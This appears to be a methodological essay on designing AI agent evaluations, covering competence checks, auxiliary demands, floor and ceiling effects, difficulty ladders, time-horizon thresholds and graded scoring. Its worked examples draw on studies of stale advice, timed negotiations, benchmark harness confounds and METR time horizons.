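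Selecting items by a single run can create a false deficit, because the agent solves some items by luck. Suppose an agent with no deficit has a 60% chance of solving any item in either condition. The researcher runs 100 items once in the favourable condition and keeps the 60 or so that the agent solves. The agent's favourable score on these items is 100% by construction, but it will still score about 60% in the test condition. The researcher would therefore measure a deficit of about 40 points that comes entirely from how the items were selected.

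This is plausible. When Su and colleagues repeated some runs, the judge's verdict on whether the advice was out of date stayed the same throughout in only 35 of 48 cases. The remedy is to use one set of runs to choose the items and another to measure the favourable score.

Item checks also give each model a different test. They retain nearly every item for a strong model but only the easy ones for a weak model, so the sizes of the models' drops aren't comparable. For most agent evaluations, marking each model on each necessary skill seems the better default, with item checks added when there are enough repeated runs to support them.

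### A worked example: the appointment that has passed

Su and colleagues studied what they call session rekindling, in which a user returns to an old conversation after a long gap. In one episode, a user tells an assistant on 1 March 2026 about a medical check-up booked for 6 May, and the notes include advice on fasting and documents. On 5 June the user returns and asks how to plan the evening. The assistant should help with the evening and treat the check-up as past, without assuming that the user attended it. Its answer is stale if it tells the user to prepare for the check-up.

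The episodes, written in Chinese, covered up to 19 kinds of event, from visa interviews to thesis defences. The researchers kept the conversation identical and changed only the time on a simulated clock. They collected 940 responses from five models. Another language model, which wasn't told the condition, judged whether each response treated the event as still to come. A second judge agreed with it on 366 of the 379 responses that both could classify.

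The date test served as the competence check. Then came conditions that supplied the target ability one step at a time.

| Condition | What the agent receives | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | A clock tool that it may call | Notice that the date matters, call the clock, compare the dates, change the advice |
| Delivered | Today's date, in the user's message | Compare the dates, change the advice |
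| Forced | The result of a clock call already made for it | Compare the dates, change the advice |
| Relation | Both dates, and a statement of whether the event has passed | Change the advice |

The next table gives the number of stale answers after the event date, out of all the responses that the judge could classify.

| Model | Date test | Natural | Delivered | Forced | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
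| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70/70 | 21/25 | 11/25 | 27/38 | 0/37 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 70/70 | 22/26 | 17/27 | 21/38 | 0/38 |
| hy3 | 70/70 | 5/26 | 2/26 | 0/37 | 0/38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69/70 | 0/21 | 0/26 | 0/37 | 0/38 |
| qwen3-vl-plus | 57/70 | 25/26 | 2/28 | 0/38 | 0/38 |

Su and colleagues also matched responses by model, event and date. Stale answers fell from 71 to 28 in 118 pairs when the user's message included the date, from 73 to 32 in 124 pairs when the clock had already run, and from 73 to 0 in 123 pairs when the agent was told how the dates related. In the last comparison, 25 of the 73 stale answers came from qwen3-vl-plus, which had trouble with past dates. Without that model, stale answers still fell from 48 to 0 in 97 pairs.

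The case for a deficit is strong for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5. Both got every date question right. They called the clock in 52 of 56 Natural responses after the event, so they could use it when it was needed. Both also stopped giving stale advice when the Relation note was present, so they could answer the user's question without returning to the old plan. Their failures are therefore unlikely to come from poor arithmetic, clumsy tool use or a general inability to give evening advice.

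It is less clear which step fails. Su and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is working out whether the event has passed, but their records of the models' written reasoning count against this. In 116 of 346 responses across the first three conditions, the model wrote in its reasoning that the date had passed, then treated the event as upcoming in its final answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5 produced 111 of these responses. These two models seem to have trouble acting on the date rather than understanding it. They had already worked out the fact that the Relation note supplied, so the note probably helped by making that fact harder to ignore.

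Of the other two models that passed the date test, hy3 gave stale advice in about a fifth of Natural responses but almost never when it had the date, which suggests a mild version of the same deficit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never gave stale advice, so it has no deficit to explain.

qwen3-vl-plus is the awkward one. It failed the past-date questions, and after the event it never called the clock, so its 25 stale answers out of 26 can't support the claim that it knows the date and ignores it. It didn't know the date. Yet when the harness gave it the clock result, it produced no stale answers in 38 attempts, better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5 did despite their perfect date scores. So it can evidently compare two dates and act on the result.

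Two results cast doubt on the date test. qwen3-vl-plus made no mistakes on the 14 questions about whether an event was still upcoming after its date. It also got every future date right, which could happen if it labelled nearly every date as future. A model that did this would get almost all future dates right and almost all past dates wrong. Perhaps the wording pushed it towards one answer. A model can fail a competence check because of the check's own auxiliary demands.

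We cannot tell why qwen3-vl-plus didn't use the clock. It may fail to infer that an evening plan depends on the date, which would be a deficit in the target ability, or it may tend not to call tools of any kind. Asking it directly for today's date, with the clock available, would help distinguish these explanations.

Avoiding stale answers is also a lower standard than giving good advice. Su and colleagues found wording associated with a completed event in 102 of 189 Relation responses, although the records did not show whether the user had attended. Their word search also caught hedged phrases, so the number of unwarranted assumptions is probably lower.

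### How auxiliary demands came into language-model testing

Linguists and psychologists have long distinguished competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to Noam Chomsky in 1965 and gives the example of a child who fails a test about false beliefs because she doesn't understand the question. In 2024, Hu and Frank tested whether auxiliary demands (what a task requires besides the capacity being tested) hurt weaker language models' performance more, as they seem to hurt younger children's.

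The researchers used two contrasts. In the first, a model either had to write an answer or only had to assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. In one puzzle, for example, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat is $3, but the correct one is $1.50. In the second contrast, the researchers either asked the model which of two sentences was more grammatical or directly compared the probabilities it assigned to each sentence. They did the same for predicting the last word of a passage.

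Hu and Frank tested 13 openly available models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They found good statistical evidence that larger models have a smaller gap between the demanding and undemanding methods on number-pattern analogies (p = 0.009) and word prediction (p = 0.005). The evidence was marginal for grammar (p = 0.046) and not significant for puzzles like the coat and chair. They also tested ten training checkpoints of one model, OLMo 7B, on analogies and word prediction. Both abilities showed up earlier in training with the less demanding method.

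There were exceptions. In the Pythia family, the gap stayed roughly flat as models grew. On grammar, the Pythia and OLMo models scored close to 50% when asked in words, about what guessing would produce. This is another floor effect, and it may have hidden any change with model size.

It isn't always obvious which method is less demanding, either. Hu and Frank acknowledge research by West and colleagues in which models did better at writing answers than at choosing among them, perhaps because the wrong options were deliberately tricky. A researcher should therefore measure whether a "favourable" condition produces higher scores before relying on it.

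Later work has more often extended the idea than repeated the experiment. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) examines the n-back test, a memory test in which people compare each item in a sequence with the one a fixed number of steps earlier. The weakest models scored 20% or less at two and three steps back. The researchers checked which version of the task the models' probabilities best fitted, and concluded that a model in this group had failed to understand the task, a failure that could be mistaken for limited memory.

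*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) raises the same possibility for much stronger models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and Kimi K3 failed a counting task with just four objects, despite doing well on a much harder reasoning benchmark. The researchers suspect that the models misread the format, but they haven't yet changed the format to check.

### Running out of turns

Checking for baseline competence doesn't reveal what kind of competence is missing. Sehgal and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.5 may stay near zero in their negotiations because its bargaining strategy is weak. Their tables show that it also hardly had time to bargain, which is another possible explanation.

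With its reasoning mode off, Claude wrote about 208 words per message, which took 83 seconds at the simulated speaking rate of 150 words a minute. At that length, the two sides together have time for fewer than three messages under a 240-second deadline and just over four under a 360-second deadline. Claude's negotiations averaged 2.9 messages. The turn-limited check on GPT-5.1-chat-latest never allowed fewer than five, so it can't show that a good negotiator would succeed in three.

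The table gives averages over the three deadlines for agents without a countdown. The speaking times are calculated from the word counts.

| Model | Words per message | Speaking time per message | Reasoning tokens per message | Messages per negotiation | Deals closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 48 | 19 s | 0 | 7.7 | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 93 | 37 s | 65 | 6.7 | 4.0% |
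| GPT-4.1 | 106 | 42 s | 0 | 5.8 | 44.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 39 s | 1,498 | 3.8 | 12.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | 208 | 83 s | 0 | 2.9 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 216 | 86 s | 61 | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 141 | 57 s | 1,792 | 2.5 | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 49 | 19 s | 2,555 | 1.9 | 0.0% |

All four configurations that averaged fewer than three messages closed at most 1% of their deals. Claude and GPT-5.1 ran short of turns because they talked too long. GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B ran short because they spent much of their time generating reasoning tokens, the text in which a model works through a problem before it replies. The harness didn't count these tokens as speaking time, but the clock kept running while the model generated them.

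Qwen3-8B gives the best comparison because the same model was tested with reasoning on and off, and its messages were almost the same length in both cases. With reasoning on, it completed about a quarter as many messages and its closure rate fell from 31% to zero. Sehgal and colleagues recognise this problem for Qwen3-8B and GPT-5 and decline to treat either as a clean test of temporal awareness. The same caution should apply to Claude and GPT-5.1.

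A shortage of turns may not be Claude's only problem, since GPT-5-mini averaged 3.8 messages and still closed 12% of its deals. Claude may also have started from poor or incomplete proposals. In this exercise, each option for a contract term is worth a set number of points to each side. With reasoning off, Claude's opening offers were worth about 10,300 points to the two sides together, compared with about 19,900 for GPT-4.1. One way to test this would be to remove the clock and limit Claude first to three turns and then to nine. If it closed deals in nine turns but not in three, a shortage of turns would be the likely explanation. Failure at both limits would give much stronger grounds for suspecting that it bargains poorly.

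### Is brevity part of the ability?

An obvious objection to treating long messages as an auxiliary problem is that they arguably show the deficit in question. The agents' instructions disclosed the speaking rate, so an agent that talks for 83 seconds at a time does so knowing that it has four minutes. Sehgal and colleagues included the speaking delay partly to make agents choose between saying more and saving time.

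The answer depends on how the first step of the procedure defines the target ability. If it is only keeping track of time, then message length is an auxiliary demand, and the researcher can cap it at, say, 50 words in every condition. If it is acting on how much time is left, then choosing to write briefly is part of the ability. A cap would make some of that choice for the agent, so success under the cap would not show that the agent can pace itself. The favourable condition should instead remove the time pressure and let the agent write at any length.

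It would also help to know how much the agent writes without a deadline. If it writes 400 words without one and 208 with one, it is adapting, though not enough, whereas 208 words in both cases would suggest a habit that it doesn't adjust. The countdown, which reminds the agent of the time left, is a partial substitute for this comparison. It shortened Claude's messages with reasoning off from 208 to 200 words, which saves three seconds, and GPT-4.1's from 106 to 98. These small reductions fit the idea of a habit.

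Reasoning time is different because an agent can hardly be at fault for failing to budget time that it wasn't told would count and that someone else partly controls. In the condition without a countdown, Sehgal and colleagues gave the agents no clock of their own, and the stated rule covered speech but not reasoning. They also left the amount of reasoning at the provider's default setting for the GPT models. It seems fairer to count reasoning time as part of the harness, and to check that each agent gets enough turns before interpreting its closure rate.

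### When the harness produces the gap

In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark that some of them had helped to build. Its agents download trade records page by page, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and submit a clean file. The models scored almost identically on most tasks. The exception was a task in which faults multiplied as the agent progressed. The 21-point gap on that task had looked like an effect of the changing conditions.

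Zhang and colleagues traced that gap to three other causes: the scaffolding around the model, the use of a single random seed (the number that fixes which faults occur), and a reasoning model that was slow relative to its step limit. They later compared rising faults with steady faults of the same average severity, using 20 seeds for each. Rising faults lowered the scores of the three models they tested by at most 1.6 points.

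Llama-3.3-70B's zero scores were misleading. It scored zero on all the main tasks when it had to do every step itself, because it submitted empty files. When the harness handled the paging and the final file, it collected about 83% of the records.

GPT-4o's failures on the duplicate-removal task had an even smaller cause, a wrong page number. In all 30 attempts, it first requested page 0, although the pages started at 1, and received an error message with an invitation to try again. In 16 attempts, it repeated that request until it stopped. In the other 14, it requested page 1 and then removed every duplicate correctly, so its 47% score depended entirely on whether it corrected the page number.

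No agent could have completed one of the tasks, because it required 750 rows in a single submission. At about 54 tokens a row, that is roughly 40,000 tokens, and the harness allowed at most 12,000. All six models that attempted it scored below 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Simple arithmetic before the first run would have shown the problem. Similarly, dividing the deadline by the length of a typical message would have shown that Claude could expect about three turns.

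A competence check can also be too easy. In the benchmark's original harness, the software retried requests, removed duplicates and submitted the file. Two leading models each scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. If a favourable condition handles that much of the task, every model will pass and the researcher will learn nothing about their competence. Researchers can easily test for this problem by running a similar script through the competence check.

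## Choosing task difficulty and scoring that leave room to move

An agent can pass its competence check and still give useless results in the main experiment, because the deadline there is so short that it never succeeds or so long that it always does. Researchers can rarely guess the right difficulty in advance, so they have to try several settings. They also need a score that keeps changing as the agent does better or worse.

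### Piloting a ladder of difficulty

A difficulty ladder is a series of versions of one task that differ in a single quantity, such as the deadline, the number of contract terms, or the number of steps the task takes (its horizon). A pilot, which is a small trial run before the main experiment, shows which part of the ladder is useful. It could go like this:

1. Run about 20 attempts at a setting that should be easy and 20 at one that should be nearly impossible. Do this with and without the help under study, such as a countdown.
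2. Try the setting halfway between them, then keep halving the gap on the side where the scores change. For times and lengths, halfway means an equal ratio, so 240 seconds is halfway between 60 and 960.
3. Drop any setting where the agent nearly always fails both with and without the help, or nearly always succeeds both ways.
4. Keep at least one setting where the agent succeeds on roughly 30 to 70% of attempts without the help, so that the help could visibly raise the score or lower it.
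5. Run the main experiment with fresh attempts, because luck in the pilot will have influenced which settings looked best.

Twenty attempts can locate the useful band of difficulty, but they can't estimate success rates within it precisely. An agent that fails all 20 could still have a true success rate of 14%, and one that succeeds ten times could have a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

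The three deadlines in the main runs of Sehgal and colleagues suited GPT-4.1 but were too short for GPT-5.1-chat-latest. Without the countdown, that model closed so few deals that a harmful aid would have gone unnoticed. A pilot would probably have shown the need to add deadlines of eight or ten minutes for that model, just as the runs without a speech delay needed deadlines of 30 and 60 seconds to show the countdown's effect.

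More time doesn't always help. In a second exercise by Sehgal and colleagues, a start-up hires an animator and the two sides bargain over eight terms. Without the countdown, GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed no deals at any deadline. With the countdown, it closed 3% at 360 seconds, 5% at 420 and 4% at 480, so two extra minutes made no clear difference. When an agent fails even with help, the researcher should probably make the rest of the task easier, for example by cutting the eight terms to three. Sehgal and colleagues suggest simpler payoffs or longer deadlines for weaker models. Fewer terms also take less time to discuss, which eases the time pressure, so the researcher has to make the change in both conditions and repeat the competence check.

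### One ladder for every model, or one for each

Giving every model the same deadlines makes their scores comparable, but some models will score at the floor or the ceiling for much of the experiment. Tuning the deadlines to each model leaves all the scores room to move, but the models are then no longer doing the same task. Without the countdown, GPT-5.1-chat-latest needed two more minutes than GPT-4.1 to reach a similar closure rate. Tuning the deadlines hides that difference, which may be the most interesting result.

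A test that is too easy for the stronger of two groups can make the gap between them look smaller than it is, because the stronger group has no room to score higher. Thomas, Patt and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence of Systematic Attenuation in the Measurement of Cognitive Deficits in Schizophrenia*, gave the n-back memory test to 50 patients with schizophrenia, 25 people from the community and 42 undergraduates. The difficulty suited the patients well, but most of the conditions were too easy for everyone else, so the test measured the patients more precisely. In a simulation, versions made up mainly of 1-back and 2-back trials shrank the patients' estimated memory deficit by as much as half, as measured by Cohen's d (the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group).

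Making the test harder for everyone would not necessarily fix a ceiling effect. *Exploring the n-back task*, a review, describes ceiling effects at low memory loads and floor effects after only a small increase. *Are working memory and glutamate concentrations involved in early-life stress* compared people with psychosis and healthy people, and found gaps of 0.37, 0.73 and 0.59 standard deviations at 0-back, 1-back and 2-back. The study had only 76 participants, so chance could explain some of that variation. Still, a researcher who had tested only 0-back would have reported no significant deficit.

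For agents, a sensible compromise is to use one difficulty ladder that covers the range of all the models, and to spend most of each model's runs on the settings where its scores change. Every model should also do some runs at settings that the others share, and even a few of these can help a lot. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, linked an old half of a benchmark to a harder new half by re-running just three reference agents. This came within one to three points of the accuracy of re-running every old model.

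### Reporting the difficulty at which an agent succeeds half the time

When a task has graded difficulty levels, a researcher can report a threshold, the difficulty at which an agent succeeds on 50% of attempts, instead of comparing percentages at one level. Strong and weak models are then each measured in the range of difficulties where their scores change, and their thresholds are in the same units.

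Sehgal and colleagues don't report thresholds, but their closure rates are enough to estimate them roughly. Without the countdown, GPT-4.1 closed 46% of deals with a 300-second deadline and 79% with a 360-second deadline, so its threshold lies between those deadlines. The table estimates thresholds by linear interpolation in log-odds between neighbouring deadlines.

| Model | Deadline for 50% closure, no countdown | Deadline for 50% closure, with countdown |
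|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 306 s | 256 s |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | above 360 s | 344 s |
| GPT-5-mini | above 360 s | 357 s |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | not reached | not reached |

The countdown saved GPT-4.1 about 50 seconds, or a sixth of the time it needed, though each of its thresholds could be off by 10 to 20 seconds through chance alone. For GPT-5.1-chat-latest and GPT-5-mini, we know only that the countdown saved some time, because even the longest deadline tested was too short for either model to reach 50% without it. Testing two longer deadlines would have shown how much time it saved them.

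Qwen3-8B closed 24%, 39% and 31% of deals as the deadline grew from 240 to 360 seconds, with no steady rise. A threshold makes sense only if success depends on the quantity being varied. The deadline seems to have mattered little for this model over this range, so fitting a curve to the three rates would give a nearly meaningless threshold.

### METR's time horizon and its ceiling

The best-known threshold for agents comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. Software engineers typically make about four attempts at each task between them, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average would. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long humans take on tasks that the agent completes half the time. GPT-4's horizon is about four minutes.

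Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the standard calculation. If p is an agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes, the model is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

Here α reflects the agent's ability, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time task length doubles. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so log₂ t = α/β and the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. The fit uses every task the agent attempted, including those far from its threshold, so a curve with the wrong shape can shift the estimated horizon.

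Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data on 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems using a curve that could bend. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A modest improvement can therefore take an agent from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, but the next tenfold increase, to five hours, takes a much larger improvement. So a threshold keeps scores away from the limits, but it doesn't guarantee that equal proportional increases in the horizon reflect equal gains in ability. Plotting success against difficulty, as Nguyen and Fithian recommend, will at least reveal a flat stretch in the curve.

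Their analysis also helps in deciding how to divide a pilot's runs among tasks. If repeated attempts at a task were independent and tasks of equal length were equally hard, agents would have succeeded every time or failed every time on about 60% of the tasks they attempted. The actual figure was 83%. Once an agent has failed a task a few times, more attempts mostly produce more failures. Trying ten different contracts twice each in a pilot is therefore more informative than trying one contract 20 times.

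Estimating a threshold also requires tasks above and below it in difficulty. METR has been running out of tasks that are too hard for the latest models. It enlarged its collection in January 2026, but its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) already noted that those models failed relatively few of the tasks. The next month, its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged collection as nearly saturated.

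According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the collection had 19 tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR could tell that the model was better than its predecessors but not by how much.

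Near the ceiling, the choice of curve also matters more, because agents fail too few of the long tasks to show which curve is right. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons (the task lengths at which they succeed four times out of five) by up to 100%.

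METR published new measurements in November 2026 in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, a collection whose hardest tasks are eight times as long as the best model's horizon would last about 11 months before models reached its ceiling.

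In one new task, METR asked models to design AI evaluations. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, so every model scored at the floor. Giving partial credit for partly useful designs would help more than running more attempts.

### A ladder whose bottom rung is too high

Some benchmarks have built-in difficulty levels. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses planning puzzles, such as a course timetable of five days by seven periods in which some of the 35 slots are empty. The agent chooses a course for each empty slot from 25 candidates, and only one combination satisfies all the rules.

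Two settings control the difficulty. The number of hidden slots, from 1 to 21, sets how many decisions the agent must make. The decoy budget, from 0 to 25, sets how many candidates look fine in their own slot but break a rule for the whole timetable, such as a limit on total cost. When Yang and colleagues varied each setting while holding the other fixed, more hidden slots led to more steps and more decoys led to lower scores.

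The full benchmark has 324 puzzles, one for each combination of settings in each of six domains. The 13 models scored from 0.6% to 84.9%, a wider spread than on benchmarks where most models get similar scores.

| Model | Score | Puzzles solved out of 324 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.6% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 3.4% | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 36.1% | 117 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 46.0% | 149 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.7% | 242 |
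| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 84.9% | 275 |

The smallest model scored near zero at almost every setting, including the easy ones. It solved two puzzles, about as many as random guessing would. In 54 of the puzzles only one slot is hidden, and a random choice among 25 candidates is right 4% of the time, so a guesser would solve about two of those and almost none of the rest.

These scores don't show whether the smallest model can plan. Even the easiest puzzle requires the agent to query candidates through a set of tools, fill the slot and signal that it has finished, and neither difficulty setting removes those demands. The smallest model averaged 284 steps per puzzle, compared with 175 for the much stronger 27B model, which suggests that the smallest model kept acting without making progress. To get its score above the floor, a researcher could add an easier level that lists the candidates' details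 in the prompt and asks only for a choice.

The settings also overlap more than they appear to. Yang and colleagues made tool calls fail at random 10% or 30% of the time, and scores fell most on puzzles with more hidden slots and decoys. A long puzzle therefore tests how well an agent recovers from errors as well as how well it plans. The overall pattern is convincing, but the score for any one combination of settings is rough, because each combination has only six puzzles, one per domain, and a single puzzle moves the score by 17 points.

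### Pass marks and graded scores

Even with well-chosen tasks, the scoring can create a floor or a ceiling. Most agent benchmarks score each attempt as a pass or a fail. In one task from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a collection of command-line tasks, the agent has to speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query but records only whether it meets a limit, so a query that barely meets the limit gets the same score of 1 as one that runs ten times faster.

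Dong and colleagues rescored existing results from ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which entrants improve a solution as far as they can. They changed only the scoring and counted tiers, or groups of models with no statistically detectable difference between them. With the official score, which averages contest performance, the top ten models fell into three tiers. When an attempt passed only if it matched the median human contestant, all ten fell into one tier. Five models passed on 39 of the 40 contests, and nearly half of all attempts beat the median human by a margin that pass/fail scoring didn't record.

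To test the obvious remedy, a higher pass mark, Dong and colleagues split 141 models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later.

| Scoring rule | Tiers in earlier top ten | Tiers in later top ten | Earlier models with zero on every contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at the median human's level | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Pass at the contest winner's level | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Pass at the level that best separated earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
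| Partial credit up to the median human, none beyond | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Six pass marks per contest | 2 | 3 | 0% |
| Graded credit, with room above the median human | 2 | 3 | 0% |

Raising the pass mark to the winner's level separated the later leaders slightly, but it left 89% of the earlier models and 73% of the later ones with zero on every contest. Setting each contest's mark at the level that half of the earlier models reached still left the later top ten tied. A single mark per contest can separate only models that perform near it. Using six marks per contest worked because each one separated models at a different level of ability.

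The graded score that Dong and colleagues recommend compares an attempt with a baseline and a reference. Let J be the quantity that the task measures, such as speed. A valid attempt scores

log(J/J_base) / log(J_ref/J_base),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3, and an invalid attempt scores 0. Suppose the reference solution is twice as fast as the baseline. An attempt that matches the reference scores 1, one four times as fast as the baseline scores 2, and one eight times as fast scores 3. Anything faster still scores 3.

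The score uses a logarithm so that it doesn't depend on the unit of measurement and successive improvements add up. Each doubling of speed, for example, should earn the same credit. In symbols, f(xy) = f(x) + f(y), and the only continuous functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm. A linear score does worse on ALE-Bench because a few contests dominate it. The top 5% of contests contribute 79% of the total, compared with 11% when the score is logarithmic.

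The upper limit of 3 also keeps any one task from contributing too much to the total score. On one task in SWE-fficiency, a benchmark about making software faster, the expert's version was only 0.1% faster than the original. Without the limit, any real improvement would have earned an enormous score, and that task would have made up a third of the total. A limit brings back a ceiling, but it affected only 4% of ALE-Bench attempts.

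One weakness of the ALE-Bench result is that Dong and colleagues had to reconstruct the release dates of 63 of the 95 later models. The 32 models with verifiable dates fell into the same tiers, three under graded credit and one under the median-human mark. The finding that each pass mark suits only one band of ability still rests mainly on this one benchmark.

Graded credit didn't help everywhere:

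- On SWE-fficiency, the pass mark already gave four tiers among seven models. Partial credit below the expert's level gave five, and adding room above it gave four. The official score is continuous but gave only one, because it uses a harmonic mean, which a few failed tasks can drag down.
- On METR's tasks, only 3.7% of attempts beat the reference. Partial credit gave three tiers, the same as pass or fail.
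- On MLE-bench, which uses data-science competitions, pass or fail gave four tiers. Graded credit gave three and blurred the differences among the leaders, because a few extreme results had too much influence.

If most attempts beat the pass mark, researchers need a scale that extends above it, and if most fall short, they need partial credit below it. If the pass mark already separates the models, changing it may only add noise.

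Many tasks have no measured quantity to grade. Dong and colleagues found one in 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks and in none of the 80 tasks they sampled from three other benchmarks. A score can also have plenty of room to move and still be too imprecise to show small differences. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, the top ten agents solved between 76% and 80% of the tasks, yet no two of them differed significantly. The tests were also unreliable, as stricter ones rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing repairs.

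A graded score must also be sensitive to the ability being tested. In the hiring negotiation, an obvious graded score is the combined value of the final offer to both sides. For GPT-5.1-chat-latest, this value averaged 19,476 points without the countdown and 19,454 with it, while the share of deals closed rose from 4% to 32%. An evaluator who replaced the closure rate with offer value would have missed the effect, because the countdown changed whether agents accepted offers but hardly changed what they offered. A more promising measure would be the number of contract terms the two sides had agreed on when time ran out, reported alongside the closure rate.

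### Measuring the real floor

An agent with no ability often scores above the lowest possible score. Someone who guesses on a true-or-false test gets about 50%, so a score of 55% is close to the floor. The score from guessing is harder to predict on an open-ended task, so the safest approach is to measure it by running an agent that acts at random, or does nothing, through the same harness and scoring.

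Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *CogArena* for ten behavioural experiments that agents complete in a web browser. They ran four inexpensive models and a random agent for ten sessions each per experiment. The random agent has no language model and presses a random valid key on each trial. The scoring has three levels, each from 0 to 1. Completion measures whether the agent got through the experiment. Accuracy compares the agent's performance with people's, with 0.5 matching the average participant. The third level measures whether the agent shows behavioural signatures, which are patterns that people reliably show, such as judging the direction of moving dots more accurately when more of them move together.

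| Level | Random agent | Four models, average |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | 1.000 | 0.750 |
| Accuracy | 0.159 | 0.345 |
| Signatures | 0.184 | 0.490 |

The averages for accuracy and signatures cover only the sessions with enough data to measure. The random agent completed every session, while the best of the four models scored 0.936 on completion. A high completion score is therefore no evidence of ability, but a low one indicates a problem, since most of the models' incomplete sessions ended because the agent declared the experiment finished too early.

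An agent that pressed keys at random scored 0.184 on signatures, well above zero, partly because a pattern in the right direction earns half credit even when it isn't statistically significant. The models' score of 0.490 is about half of the maximum, but about 37% of the way from the random agent's score to the maximum.

Fernandez and colleagues also distinguish a model that fails to show a signature from one that produces too little data to test for it. They leave untestable signatures out of a session's average, and they score a session zero if it has nothing to test. This scoring affects how models compare. One Qwen3 model came last, with a score of 26.4 out of 100 across all its sessions, but it scored 48.3 in the 41 sessions with enough data, close to the other models. Its low overall score came largely from not finishing sessions, so treating every missing measurement as evidence that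 it lacked an ability would have led to a false diagnosis.

For the hiring negotiation, one can calculate a chance level from the published payoff tables by adding the two sides' points for each option. The best possible contract is worth 23,800 points jointly, the worst complete one about 11,700, and one with every term picked at random about 17,900 on average. GPT-4.1's last offers without the countdown averaged 18,758, which is 79% of the maximum but only about 15% of the way from a random contract to the best one. GPT-5 closed just 1% of its deals but averaged 21,515, or about 61% of the way, so the model that closed the most deals did not find the best contracts. These averages may include incomplete offers, which would lower them, and the agents were instructed to maximise their own points, not the joint total.

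A trivial strategy can also reach the top of a scale. An agent that accepts the first offer will close every deal if there is time for two messages. In Su and colleagues' study of past appointments, a reply that only wished the user a pleasant evening would never count as stale advice. If a trivial strategy scores as well as a real agent, the evaluation isn't measuring what the researchers intended.

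### A mid-range score can still mislead

With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-8B closed just over 31% of its deals with or without the countdown, a rate that would pass any test for floor and ceiling effects. But with the countdown, its last offers were worth an average of only 6,457 points to the two sides combined. That is less than the 9,000 they would have got with no deal, since each side had an outside option worth 4,500.

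The average covers the last offer in every negotiation, accepted or not, so it doesn't show that Qwen3-8B signed contracts worse than walking away. But the worst complete contract is worth about 11,700 points, so if blank terms and values that weren't on the list earned nothing, many of the last offers must have included one or the other.

The spread of the values supports this reading. Suppose that a share q of the last offers were worth v points each and the rest were worth nothing. The mean would be qv and the standard deviation v√(q(1 − q)), so the squared ratio of mean to standard deviation would be q/(1 − q). Sehgal and colleagues report a mean of 6,457 and a standard deviation of 8,670 with the countdown, which gives q = 36% and v of about 18,100. Without the countdown, the figures are 9,108 and 9,072, which give q = 50% and again v of about 18,100. Both conditions therefore give about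 the same value for a filled-in offer, and it is close to that of a random contract, although real offers won't divide so neatly into two kinds.

If this is right, the countdown left the closure rate unchanged but raised the share of empty or invalid last offers from about half to nearly two thirds. The closure rate alone would suggest that the countdown had no effect. However, an agent may leave the proposal field blank when it accepts the other side's terms, so some of the empty offers may belong to successful deals. Reporting the value of accepted contracts separately would resolve this ambiguity.

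CogArena's average for signatures has a similar problem. Fernandez and colleagues divide the signatures into capacities, which good performance requires, and biases or preferences, which it doesn't require. The models reproduced 31% of the testable capacities and 66% of the testable biases, so much of their 0.490 average comes from patterns that an ideal agent might not show.

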